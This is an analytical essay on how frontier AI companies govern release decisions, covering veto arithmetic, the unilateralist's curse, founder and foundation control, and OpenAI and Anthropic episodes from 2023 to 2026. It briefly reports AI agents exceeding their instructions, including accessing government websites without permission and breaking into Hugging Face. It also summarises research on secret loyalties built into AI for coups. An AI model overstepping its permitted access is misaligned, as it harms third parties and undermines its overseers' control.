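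Requiring more approvals always stops some bad proposals and some good ones. In the example, a second judge with a veto stops p(1 − p), or about 21%, of the bad models and the same 21% of the good ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what Sah and Stiglitz call the quality of the portfolio, which they measure by

β = (share of proposals that are bad × loss from a bad one) / (share that are good × gain from a good one)

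If β is 1, the veto makes no difference on average. If β is above 1, the veto is worth having. With five judges as error-prone as those in the example, their formula for the best k gives these answers:

- a simple majority if β is between about 0.45 and 2.2
- four out of five if β is between 2.2 and 11
- all five if β is between 11 and 57

Above 57, even five approvals would not justify a release.

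People who disagree about vetoes on AI releases may be disagreeing about β. Suppose one model in a hundred is bad, and a bad model does a thousand times as much harm as a good model does good. Then β is about 10, and four of the five judges should have to agree to a release. Someone who thinks bad models are a hundred times rarer would get a β of about 0.1 and want hardly any scrutiny. The calculation assumes that a very harmful model is no easier for the judges to recognise than a mildly bad one, so it applies to hidden dangers and overstates the need for a veto when the danger is obvious.

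Sah and Stiglitz also found that when judges are equally prone to both kinds of error, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the judges improve. Better safety tests would therefore weaken the case for requiring unanimity. A hierarchy, in which any judge can veto a proposal, does less evaluation than a committee of the same size because it drops a proposal at the first refusal, but it takes longest to approve one. A competitor may get ahead in that time, so adding a second judge has a drawback even when both judges approve.

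### Four companies that can each act alone

The 77% in the table is an instance of the "unilateralist's curse". *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how, when several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides. Someone is therefore more likely to take a harmful step as the number of parties grows, even if all of them are unselfish and unbiased. The curse also applies in reverse when each party can block a step, because the most pessimistic one then decides and good proposals fail too often.

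One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction. At first he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. AI companies rely on the same kind of estimate when they justify a release by what a rival might do.

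One careful company can do little to reduce the 77% chance that at least one of the four releases a bad model. If it never released the model, the chance that one of the other three would is still 67%. If it kept competing but added an independent second judge, the overall chance would be 70%. If all four companies added one, that chance would fall to 33%, while the chance that at least one of them released a good model would only drop from 99% to 93%. The public loses much less from vetoes when every company has one, because if one company wrongly holds back a good model, another will probably release it.

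These figures assume that a second release of the same kind of model does no further harm. If each release adds its own danger, for example because each company's safeguards can fail separately, a company that stayed out would prevent more harm, removing a quarter of the expected total.

Anthropic seems to accept that it cannot solve the problem alone. Mowshowitz read its prospectus to mean that the company will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that the rest of what it calls "Pacing the Frontier" has to happen across the industry.

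Repeated assessment by one company can have the same effect as competition. If a single company reassesses the bad model four times, with an independent error each time, and releases it at the first favourable answer, the probability of release is also 77%. A refusal therefore protects the public only if the company must have new evidence to reopen the question.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed several ways to counter the curse. Each party can demand a more favourable estimate before it acts, since its decision will matter only if it is the most optimistic. They calculated the best threshold for a case where true values vary as much as the judges' errors. On the scale used here, each of four companies should release a model only if its estimate is above 2. That would cut the chance of a bad release from 77% to 24%, but also the chance of a good one from 99% to 77%. *Rational unilateralists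 aren't so cursed* likewise argues against treating the curse as a flaw in all agents, including those who allow for their own fallibility.

The parties can also decide together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended their work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. Frontier AI companies would find this harder because they have investors and far more money at stake.

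Defenders of strong founders could reply that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle, for example, Daniel Ellsberg probably should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, because most others with access would have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a society that is too deferential may benefit from some unilateral action. Their answer could support an employee who exposes a danger against the majority's wishes. It gives less support to a founder who wants to release a model that most informed people consider dangerous, because a release may be impossible to undo.

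### Where the advantage of a group disappears

The advantage of having several judges depends on them making different mistakes. Judges at one company read the same test results, and if a test misses a danger, they will probably all miss it. Suppose the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5. Two judges who must agree will then release the bad model 16% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. A majority of five will release it 27% of the time instead of 17%, which is hardly better than the 31% for one judge. Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse, since companies that make the same mistakes behave more like one company. With the same correlation, the chance that at least one of the four releases the model falls from 77% to 60%.

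Financial interests can bias everyone's estimates in the same direction. If all the judges own shares and overrate the release by 1, the bad model looks neutral on average. A single judge and a majority of five will then each release it half the time. Two judges who must both agree will release it 25% of the time, so a veto still helps even when majority voting doesn't. Bostrom and colleagues made the related point that majority voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent.

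They also noticed that some likely opponents never get a vote. A person who thought a project was a bad idea may not have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can carry it out favours going ahead. Many people who consider frontier AI too dangerous to build have presumably not joined a company that builds it, so even a vote among all four companies would leave them out.

A second judge may also see the danger and keep quiet. If she gives way half the time when she disagrees with the founder, the chance of releasing the bad model is 20%, twice what it would be if she stood firm. If the founder chose her because she always agrees with him, the chance returns to 31%. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, also found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised.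 This fits evidence from ordinary companies that powerful chief executives produce more variable results. An excellent founder may well choose an excellent board, but a board chosen by the founder is least likely to help when his judgment is poor.

The strongest argument for trusting the founder is that he may know more than the people checking him. Suppose five outside directors make independent errors with a standard deviation of 4, twice the founder's. A majority vote among them is then no better than the founder's judgment alone. They release the bad model 32% of the time, against his 31%, and the good model 68% of the time, against his 69%. Goshen and Hamdani's theory of a founder's vision also assumes that he sees something others cannot, but it concerns whether a product will succeed. A founder who is right about that may have no special insight into whether the product could help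 someone make a biological weapon.

### The second judge at each company

At Meta and SpaceX, the founder can replace any other judge of risk. A good adviser may correct many of Zuckerberg's or Musk's errors, but neither founder has to follow advice. The figures for one judge therefore fit their companies best, unless the founders choose to defer.

OpenAI has an actual second judge in its Safety and Security Committee. According to emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Altman suggested a similar check to Musk in November 2015, before the company launched. He proposed that its bylaws require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The committee has twice asked for a delay, so it does not always agree with management. But it depends on the company's information, so its errors are probably correlated with Altman's. Kolter and Christiano, the only Foundation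 directors who do not also sit on the board of the business, come closest to the independent second judge in the example, provided the rest of the committee does not outvote them.

Anthropic's board is the second judge of its release decisions, if those decisions reach it. The trustees who choose most of the board do not share management's financial bias. Shortly before the listing, the Trust's three sitting directors were Vas Narasimhan, Chris Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, according to loops. None of them is an AI researcher, so they may usefully make different mistakes from Amodei, but they may also make larger ones or rely on his staff to explain the evidence. Anthropic's outside judges are therefore probably more independent than most of OpenAI's, though OpenAI's committee has the clearer right to block a release.

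### Control over advanced AI as a danger in itself

In the models so far, the danger comes from a well-meaning person's mistakes. OpenAI's founders worried early on about what one person could do if he controlled advanced AI. In 2017 they were planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60% of the equity.

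In an email that September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. On a board of 16, his side would have seven votes and he would have about a quarter of the influence, which he called his minimum. All but one of the existing members would have to agree to the addition or removal of most directors. He expected boards of good people to be reasonable, and wrote that if everyone else on the board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose".

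A week later, Musk's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They acknowledged that he had said he did not want this, but the negotiations had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They feared that as the company made progress, he would change his mind about giving up control. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was close to AGI, so a threat to leave would no longer restrain him. They saw no reason to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to" when other structures were possible.

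Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left the board the following February. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* described the dispute as a power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection is likely to favour its side. But in the same message, Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgment during the negotiations and did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive. Although they believed the future of the world was at stake, they admitted that they had kept their concerns to themselves because they were afraid of losing both Musk and Altman as partners.

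Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out in more detail how the head of an AI company could seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who tries to take over a country today needs soldiers, officials and other staff to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would weaken that check. Davidson and his co-authors described three ways in which this could happen:

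- A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
- He could have secret loyalties built into systems that other institutions, including the armed forces, later adopt.
- He could keep the strongest capabilities for himself, such as those for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

Hadshar has since argued that power could become extremely concentrated even without a coup. She told Qureshi in a podcast interview that existing checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. A small group with a vast and very fast AI workforce might get around them.

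A coup by the head of a company would probably require AI well beyond that of other companies and governments, or hidden loyalties that nobody detects. Competition between four companies of similar strength makes such a lead less likely, but it worsens the unilateralist's curse. Merging the companies under one cautious decision-maker would reduce the chance of a bad release from 77% to 31% in the example, but would also give that person much more power. Several companies that each have an independent second judge would limit both dangers, but would cause some delay.

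### Whether someone could capture the trustees

A trust or a charity's board could also fall under the control of someone who wants power. To estimate the difference this makes, suppose any given person has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse control over advanced AI. With one founder in charge, the risk is 10%. If it takes three of five trustees, and their characters are independent, the risk is

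10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

This advantage shrinks if the trustees are friends, share a patron or select one another. At Anthropic, a bad majority of trustees could fill later vacancies with its allies, and the Trust could outlast any founder. Bilanz described the Trust as opaque, so outsiders would have trouble noticing a gradual takeover.

At OpenAI, a faction that gained the support of six of the Foundation's 11 directors could appoint the whole board of the business. The state attorneys general could then go to court. At Anthropic, the founders and employees may be able to overrule the Trust. They could use that power to protect the company from corrupt trustees, but they could also use it against honest ones.

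Trustees who wanted to misuse AI would need the company's managers to cooperate, or would have to replace them. A chief executive already directs the staff and has access to the models, and could hide misuse from a board that meets a few times a year. By the time the board found out, the chief executive might be hard to dismiss. Trustees can therefore reduce the danger of a founder seizing power only if someone independent can inspect how the company uses its own models, including unreleased ones.

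## Statistical studies of founder-controlled, foundation-owned and benefit companies

Researchers have compared thousands of ordinary companies by who controls them. Most of these studies measure how well investors did, and a few measure how much risk the companies took. They test several of the claims made in favor of founder control and foundation ownership, but they cannot directly show how a founder or a foundation would handle a dangerous AI model.

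### What investors in founder-controlled companies earned

Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) reports that 37 of the 90 operating companies that listed in the United States in 2025 (41%) had dual-class shares, compared with under 7% in 2000. Ritter also calculated the average three-year return for investors who bought at the end of the first day's trading.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Three-year return | Minus the market's return | Minus the return on similar older companies |
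|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, one class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

Dual-class technology companies returned more than twice as much as other technology companies, but the two groups listed at different times. Nearly half of the dual-class companies listed between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7% of the others. About a fifth of the others listed in 1999 or 2000, around the peak of the dot-com bubble. Subtracting the market's return only partly corrects for this, because technology shares fell much further than the market when the bubble burst. A few very successful companies can also raise an average taken over 309 companies. The figures don't show that founder control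 raises returns, though they are hard to reconcile with the view that investors in such companies usually do badly.

### Votes, ownership and a company's value

Founder control can lower a company's value without lowering its shareholders' returns. If investors expect a founder to waste money, they will pay less for the shares at the start and may then earn a normal return. Many studies therefore use Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

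*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that among American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, Tobin's q rose with insiders' share of the equity and fell with their share of the votes. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey of this research, reports that insiders had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity on average.

The main difficulty is that companies with dual-class shares differ from others in many ways besides their voting rights. Gompers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by using characteristics that predict dual-class status, such as whether a company bears a person's name. Adams and Ferreira object that such a name often indicates a founder or family, whose presence may itself affect the company's value. In the tests by Gompers and colleagues, the result for votes lost almost all its statistical significance,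 while the result for equity kept most of it. This suggests that investors should worry more about a founder with little stock than about one with many votes. On that view, Musk's 46% of SpaceX is better for investors than Zuckerberg's 13.5% of Meta or the 1.8% that Anthropic's founders will have after their gifts.

Masulis, Wang and Xie found similar results in a study of 503 dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003. Chief executives earned more, and investors reacted worse to acquisitions, at companies where insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the equity by more. But the study used only the ratio of votes to equity, so its results cannot show whether insiders' voting power or their small equity stakes were responsible.

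In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry, and followed them as they aged. At the end of the first year, average Tobin's q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the single-class companies, a premium of 14%. After adjusting for other differences, they found an average premium of 0.17 in q over the first six years and an average discount of 0.20 from the seventh year on. The timing of the change is uncertain because in two of their three robustness checks the discount appeared only after nine years or more.

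The early premium appeared in companies whose founders still held senior positions and were 49 or younger at the listing. Zuckerberg fits that description, as he was 28 when Meta listed, but Meta has now been public for 14 years. Musk was in his fifties when SpaceX listed.

Kim and colleagues studied companies before and after they changed their share structure between 1971 and 2022. About 230 adopted dual-class shares after listing, and about 350 abolished them. Adoption raised Tobin's q by 0.21 relative to companies that kept a single class. This gain essentially disappeared after ten years, but the number of patents stayed higher. Adopters and single-class companies moved in parallel before the change, which makes it more likely that the new structure caused the difference, although a founder might still choose to switch when he expects a success that outsiders cannot yet see.

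For AI, a lasting rise in innovation is not clearly good news. It could mean that founder-controlled companies reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

The two studies also differ on time limits for extra votes. Cremers and colleagues favour letting outside shareholders vote on the structure after seven years, when the average discount appears. Kim and colleagues found that abolishing dual-class shares at first lowered q in companies with no planned expiry but had no discernible effect in companies with one. They suggest that an expiry date weakens a founder's incentive to invest effort from the start.

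Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, when they were very common there. This gives researchers a rare chance to study companies that did not choose to change their share structure. According to a 2025 study that Adams and Ferreira review, share prices fell slightly at companies that had used dual-class shares from the beginning and rose at those that had adopted them later. This fits the idea that founder control helps young companies most. However, all the companies reacted to the same news at the same time, so the result is less certain than the number of companies suggests.

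### Why the results conflict

In the 1990s, many dual-class companies were family businesses, media companies or subsidiaries that a parent had listed separately. A study of 253 dual-class listings from 1990 to 1998 found that, from the start, investors paid less for them relative to earnings than for single-class companies. Since about 2015, the typical dual-class company has been a technology company led by a founder. The early premium in later data may therefore reflect the kind of company as much as its voting structure.

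Cremers and colleagues found the premium only when they compared dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size in the same industry. In the raw averages for all companies, dual-class companies had a lower q than single-class companies even in the first year.

About 44% of companies with a founder in a senior position at listing were still listed eight years later, compared with 34% of those without one. The valuations for later years therefore leave out most of the original companies, including failures and successful businesses that were acquired.

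Founders with strong prospects are more likely to get control. Aggarwal and colleagues, whose work Adams and Ferreira summarise, found that founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of American listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. Founders obtained more votes when private investors had more money available, because they could refuse to list on worse terms. So a high valuation may lead to founder control rather than result from it. Anthropic's founders gained their special voting share just before the listing, when investors were in a weak position to object.

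Dual-class shares do not always give founders control. Field and Lowry studied companies that listed from 1988 to 2017 and found that only about a third of those with dual-class shares had a founder as chief executive or chair. In nearly 60% of the dual-class companies, the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes. Averages across dual-class companies are therefore a poor guide to Zuckerberg or Musk, who can each win any shareholder vote alone.

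### Whether extra votes keep a founder in office

Chief executives of dual-class companies do not seem much harder to replace than those of single-class companies. Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared 79 dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with twice as many similar single-class companies. Half of the chief executives had left within 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and within 4.4 years at the single-class ones. Takeovers explained the whole difference, since buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the single-class ones. The annual chance of a replacement without a takeover was almost the same, at 7.0% and 7.6%.

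Adams and Ferreira found a similar pattern in 3,290 listings from 2000 to 2025. Founders who had stepped down as chief executive did so an average of 5.2 years after listing at dual-class companies and 5.4 years at the others. Among companies still listed after seven years, 75% of dual-class companies had kept a founder as chief executive, compared with 67% of the others.

This counts against the idea that founders mainly want extra votes to keep their jobs. But a founder who steps down as chief executive can keep his votes and choose his successor, as Google's founders did. Where a founder has most of the votes, he usually decides when to leave, so a normal average tenure does not mean that anyone could dismiss him in a crisis.

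### Powerful chief executives and variable results

*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) tested a prediction from Sah and Stiglitz's work on group decisions, that a company will have more very good and very bad results if one person's judgment errors go uncorrected. The data covered 336 companies in the 1998 Fortune 500 from 1992 to 1999. A chief executive counted as more powerful if he or she was a founder, was the only executive on the board, or held several top titles.

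Average returns varied about twice as much from company to company among the fifth with the most powerful chief executives as among the fifth with the least powerful. After adjusting for size, age, industry and other factors, founder status had the clearest effect. A company's monthly return typically differed by 6.5 percentage points from what the market's movement predicted, and a founder in charge added about 1.2 points to that difference.

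Founder-run companies were also more profitable on average, so their variability did not come simply from bad management. But the sample includes only companies that were large in 1998 and omits any that collapsed earlier. Adams and colleagues thought this omission would make the effect of power look smaller than it is. The selection could also exaggerate the effect for founders, because a young company had to grow unusually fast to be included.

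Later studies have given mixed results. Silveira and Barros (2012), in *Concentration of Power and Corporate Performance Variability*, found less volatility under more powerful leaders in 204 French companies. They suggested that some leaders avoid risk because their fortunes depend on the company or because they want to preserve it for their families. They also cited two American studies from 2008 that did not confirm the original result, including one that found the opposite.

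*CEO power and firm risk* (Aldawsari, Choudhry and Luo, 2024) found that share prices were more volatile at companies with powerful chief executives, based on 12,836 company-years of data from the G7 countries between 2006 and 2021. The link held during the 2007 financial crisis but disappeared during the pandemic, perhaps because an unfamiliar danger made confident leaders more careful. If so, the finding is mildly encouraging for AI, where the dangers are also unfamiliar. However, companies could already see the danger in the pandemic, whereas an AI founder may have to act before anyone has seen the harm.

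Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure power. In the 2005 study, only founder status was linked to greater variability in all three outcomes (returns, profits and q), while holding several titles made no clear difference to any of them. The French study combined a leader's personal characteristics with how the board worked. The evidence that founders produce more extreme results is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that powerful chief executives in general do.

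Chief executives may also have little effect on share prices compared with other factors. Board Agenda (2021) reported a study by Bris and Zargari in which chief executives explained only about 2% of the variability in stock returns. But a chief executive with little influence on an average year's return could make one disastrous decision.

### Companies owned by foundations

Many companies in Northern Europe have a foundation as their main owner, including the brewer Carlsberg, the engineering company Bosch and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) define these "enterprise foundations" as self-governing bodies that own companies and have no owners themselves. Their history is the longest record of bodies without a profit motive controlling large businesses.

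*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996), an early study, compared the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. Those owned by foundations performed slightly better than those with private owners or dispersed shareholders. Because the sample included only the largest companies, it left out foundation-owned companies that never grew or had already failed. Other research broadly finds that foundation-owned companies have similar profits, slower growth and less risk than other companies.

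*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), the main Danish study of how foundations behave as owners, found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, had less debt and replaced their managers less often. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

Foundation-owned companies survive longer partly because these foundations' charters oblige them to keep the company going. A foundation may support a weak business that another owner would sell or close. A record of preserving companies is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Trust would restrain its company at great cost.

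Low turnover among managers can protect a chief executive who gives up a quick profit, but it can also mean that the foundation is slow to remove a bad one. Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies owned by Danish foundations performed better financially where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers. By that measure, OpenAI's overlapping boards are a weakness.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ from Danish foundation-owned companies in how they raise money. They need enormous amounts of outside capital to compete, whereas a foundation that wants to preserve a steady business can borrow little and grow slowly.

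One line of research bears more directly on harm to outsiders. Copenhagen Business School's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* describes a study of listed companies around the world from 2003 to 2020, in which foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social ratings than comparable companies. This is some evidence that such owners care about more than profit. However, these ratings depend heavily on what a company discloses and which policies it adopts, and they can miss dangers nobody has thought to report.

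Much of this work comes from researchers partly funded by the foundations. The Danish study's *Corrigendum* (2019) added that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had supported the project. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also endowed Thomsen's professorship, and the Carlsberg Foundation gave him a grant of about 1 million kroner in 2020. Funding does not make the results wrong, but independent replications would be valuable. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of evidence from Europe and the United States, is favourable overall but cautions that success requires a climate of good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

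### Public benefit corporations

There is little comparable evidence on public benefit corporations. No Delaware court is known to have held directors liable for failing to balance profit and public benefit, but the lack of such rulings does not show that directors generally comply, because so few people are entitled to sue.

There is also no reliable count of how often companies drop public benefit corporation status. Lists of current public benefit corporations leave out those that have dropped it, so a researcher would have to trace the charter of every company that ever had it. xAI dropped the status quietly, and a less prominent company that did the same might never be counted.

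### The problem of rare disasters

A company that took a reckless risk and avoided disaster would look well managed in most of these studies. In the earlier example of a model worth $10 billion with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, release would raise the company's value 999 times out of 1,000. A researcher who measured only returns would count those 999 releases as successes.

Comparing founders and other leaders by counting disasters would require far more companies than exist. If each of the 563 dual-class companies in Cremers and colleagues' matched sample released one model with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, there would still be a 57% chance of no disaster. If the risk were 2 in 1,000 under founders and 1 in 1,000 under other leaders, a study would need about 23,500 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.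 Ritter's list contains 9,343 listings of all kinds since 1980.

The four AI companies are also unusual in size, speed and control. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion five years after its founding in 2021, so a founder premium that fades after seven to ten years is hard to apply to it. In Cremers and colleagues' data, insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the equity by an average of 15 percentage points at listing and 23 points eight years later. The same gap is about 36 points for Musk at SpaceX, 47 for Zuckerberg at Meta and 48 for Anthropic's founders.

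Founders' behavior once they have control may be a better guide than their investors' returns. Only about 20% of dual-class companies gave up the structure within ten years of listing, and companies became less likely to do so as they aged. That record gives little reason to rely on Zuckerberg or Musk to hand over control voluntarily before AI becomes much more dangerous.

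## OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's charity and Anthropic's trust have faced several tests since 2023, which are more direct evidence about such structures than averages across ordinary companies. Each episode raises the questions of who had the power to decide, whether they used it, and what they lost by doing so. The most important question is whether the company's managers would have done the same thing anyway, because if so, the outcome is evidence about the managers, not the structure.

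### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. Three other directors had left earlier that year, so four votes were enough to remove anyone. The bylaws did not require warning or a formal meeting.

Sutskever wrote a report on Altman's leadership at the other directors' request. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating a poor environment for developing safe AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), an account of Sutskever's later testimony. The board relied partly on this report when it voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman.

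| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as a director. Brockman quits the company, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. |
| 18 November | Investors press for Altman's return, and the board discusses it. |
| 19 November | Talks fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, as chief executive. |
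| 20 November | 745 of about 770 employees threaten to resign unless the board does. Sutskever signs their letter. Microsoft has offered them jobs. |
| 21 November | The board agrees to bring Altman back, with mostly new directors. |

Nobody had the legal power to overrule the board. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on it, and the employees had no vote. The employees could leave, however, and Microsoft's offer to hire them meant they could keep their colleagues and continue similar work. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could survive OpenAI's collapse much better than the board could.

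Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had received no warning of the dismissal and considered the board's handling of it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from founding a new company or joining Google or xAI. Sutskever said he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

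The directors won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. But the other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board. Nadella and Altman exchanged texts about who should join it, and OpenAI gave Microsoft a nonvoting observer seat.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to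 respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Altman then rejoined the board.

If that finding is right, the crisis did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests. Sutskever's report addressed the conditions for safe development, and Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. A board cannot oversee safety if it cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it. The successor board commissioned the review and published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed this evidence.

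The board removed Altman, which management would not have done, but the removal lasted only four days. The board might have kept him out for longer if it had explained its reasons, told Microsoft in advance and had a permanent successor ready. However, the staff were also waiting to sell shares whose value depended on the company's stability, and better preparation would not have removed that incentive.

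### The attempt to end nonprofit control

OpenAI later tried to change its structure through the plan that would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. The nonprofit's directors could have rejected the plan, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware defended the nonprofit's power more effectively than the directors did. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general, who could have gone to court to block it. The settlement that October left the nonprofit in control of the business's board.

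OpenAI's managers probably would not have kept nonprofit control without this pressure, since they had proposed to end it. The attorneys general may not deserve all the credit, because Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and former employees were campaigning against the plan. But OpenAI needed a promise from the states not to object, which no one else could give.

The managers and investors still got much of what they wanted. The states preserved the charity's control but not the old limits on how much investors could earn. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of the trial, the restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave the company rights to technology developed after AGI, which the original agreements had withheld.

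### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. By the trial in spring 2026, his claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He sought $150 billion in damages.

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said substantial evidence supported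 it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also never reached the questions of whether Microsoft had helped and whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him. The judge disallowed most questions about the attorneys general and the 2025 restructuring because those events came after Musk sued.

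The case shows the weakness of relying on a donor to enforce a charity's mission. A donor has to notice the problem and sue within the time limit, and may have other motives. Musk owned a competitor and had once sought control of OpenAI.

The lawsuit did produce useful evidence, though. The trial produced Sutskever's and Nadella's sworn accounts of the events of 2023. It also produced Zico Kolter's statement that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested two delays, which the public might not otherwise have learned about.

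### OpenAI postpones its listing and slows down

On 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict, news broke that OpenAI had confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing (Grinstein, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, 2026). OpenAI said in its announcement that "it may be a while", because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company (quoted in AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026).

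On 11 September, Altman said that OpenAI would not list in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety. He also credited the company's complicated structure, which he said OpenAI had put up with so that it could make decisions that were not obviously good for shareholders. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also cites an earlier explanation from the *New York Times*, which reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 and that a top consideration was SpaceX's listing, after which the shares had jumped and then fallen sharply.

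The *Times* reported the market explanation before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Safety concerns may have decided the matter, but OpenAI was already inclined to wait. Altman did not mention any instruction from the Foundation, and managers would probably have made the same decision without one.

By waiting to list, OpenAI went without the kind of money Anthropic raised in its own listing, which brought in well over $100 billion. Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue, with more than $65 billion against roughly $40 billion, according to ThePrint.

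OpenAI also slowed its work on models, starting with measures it announced in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after AI agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*.

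Days later, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

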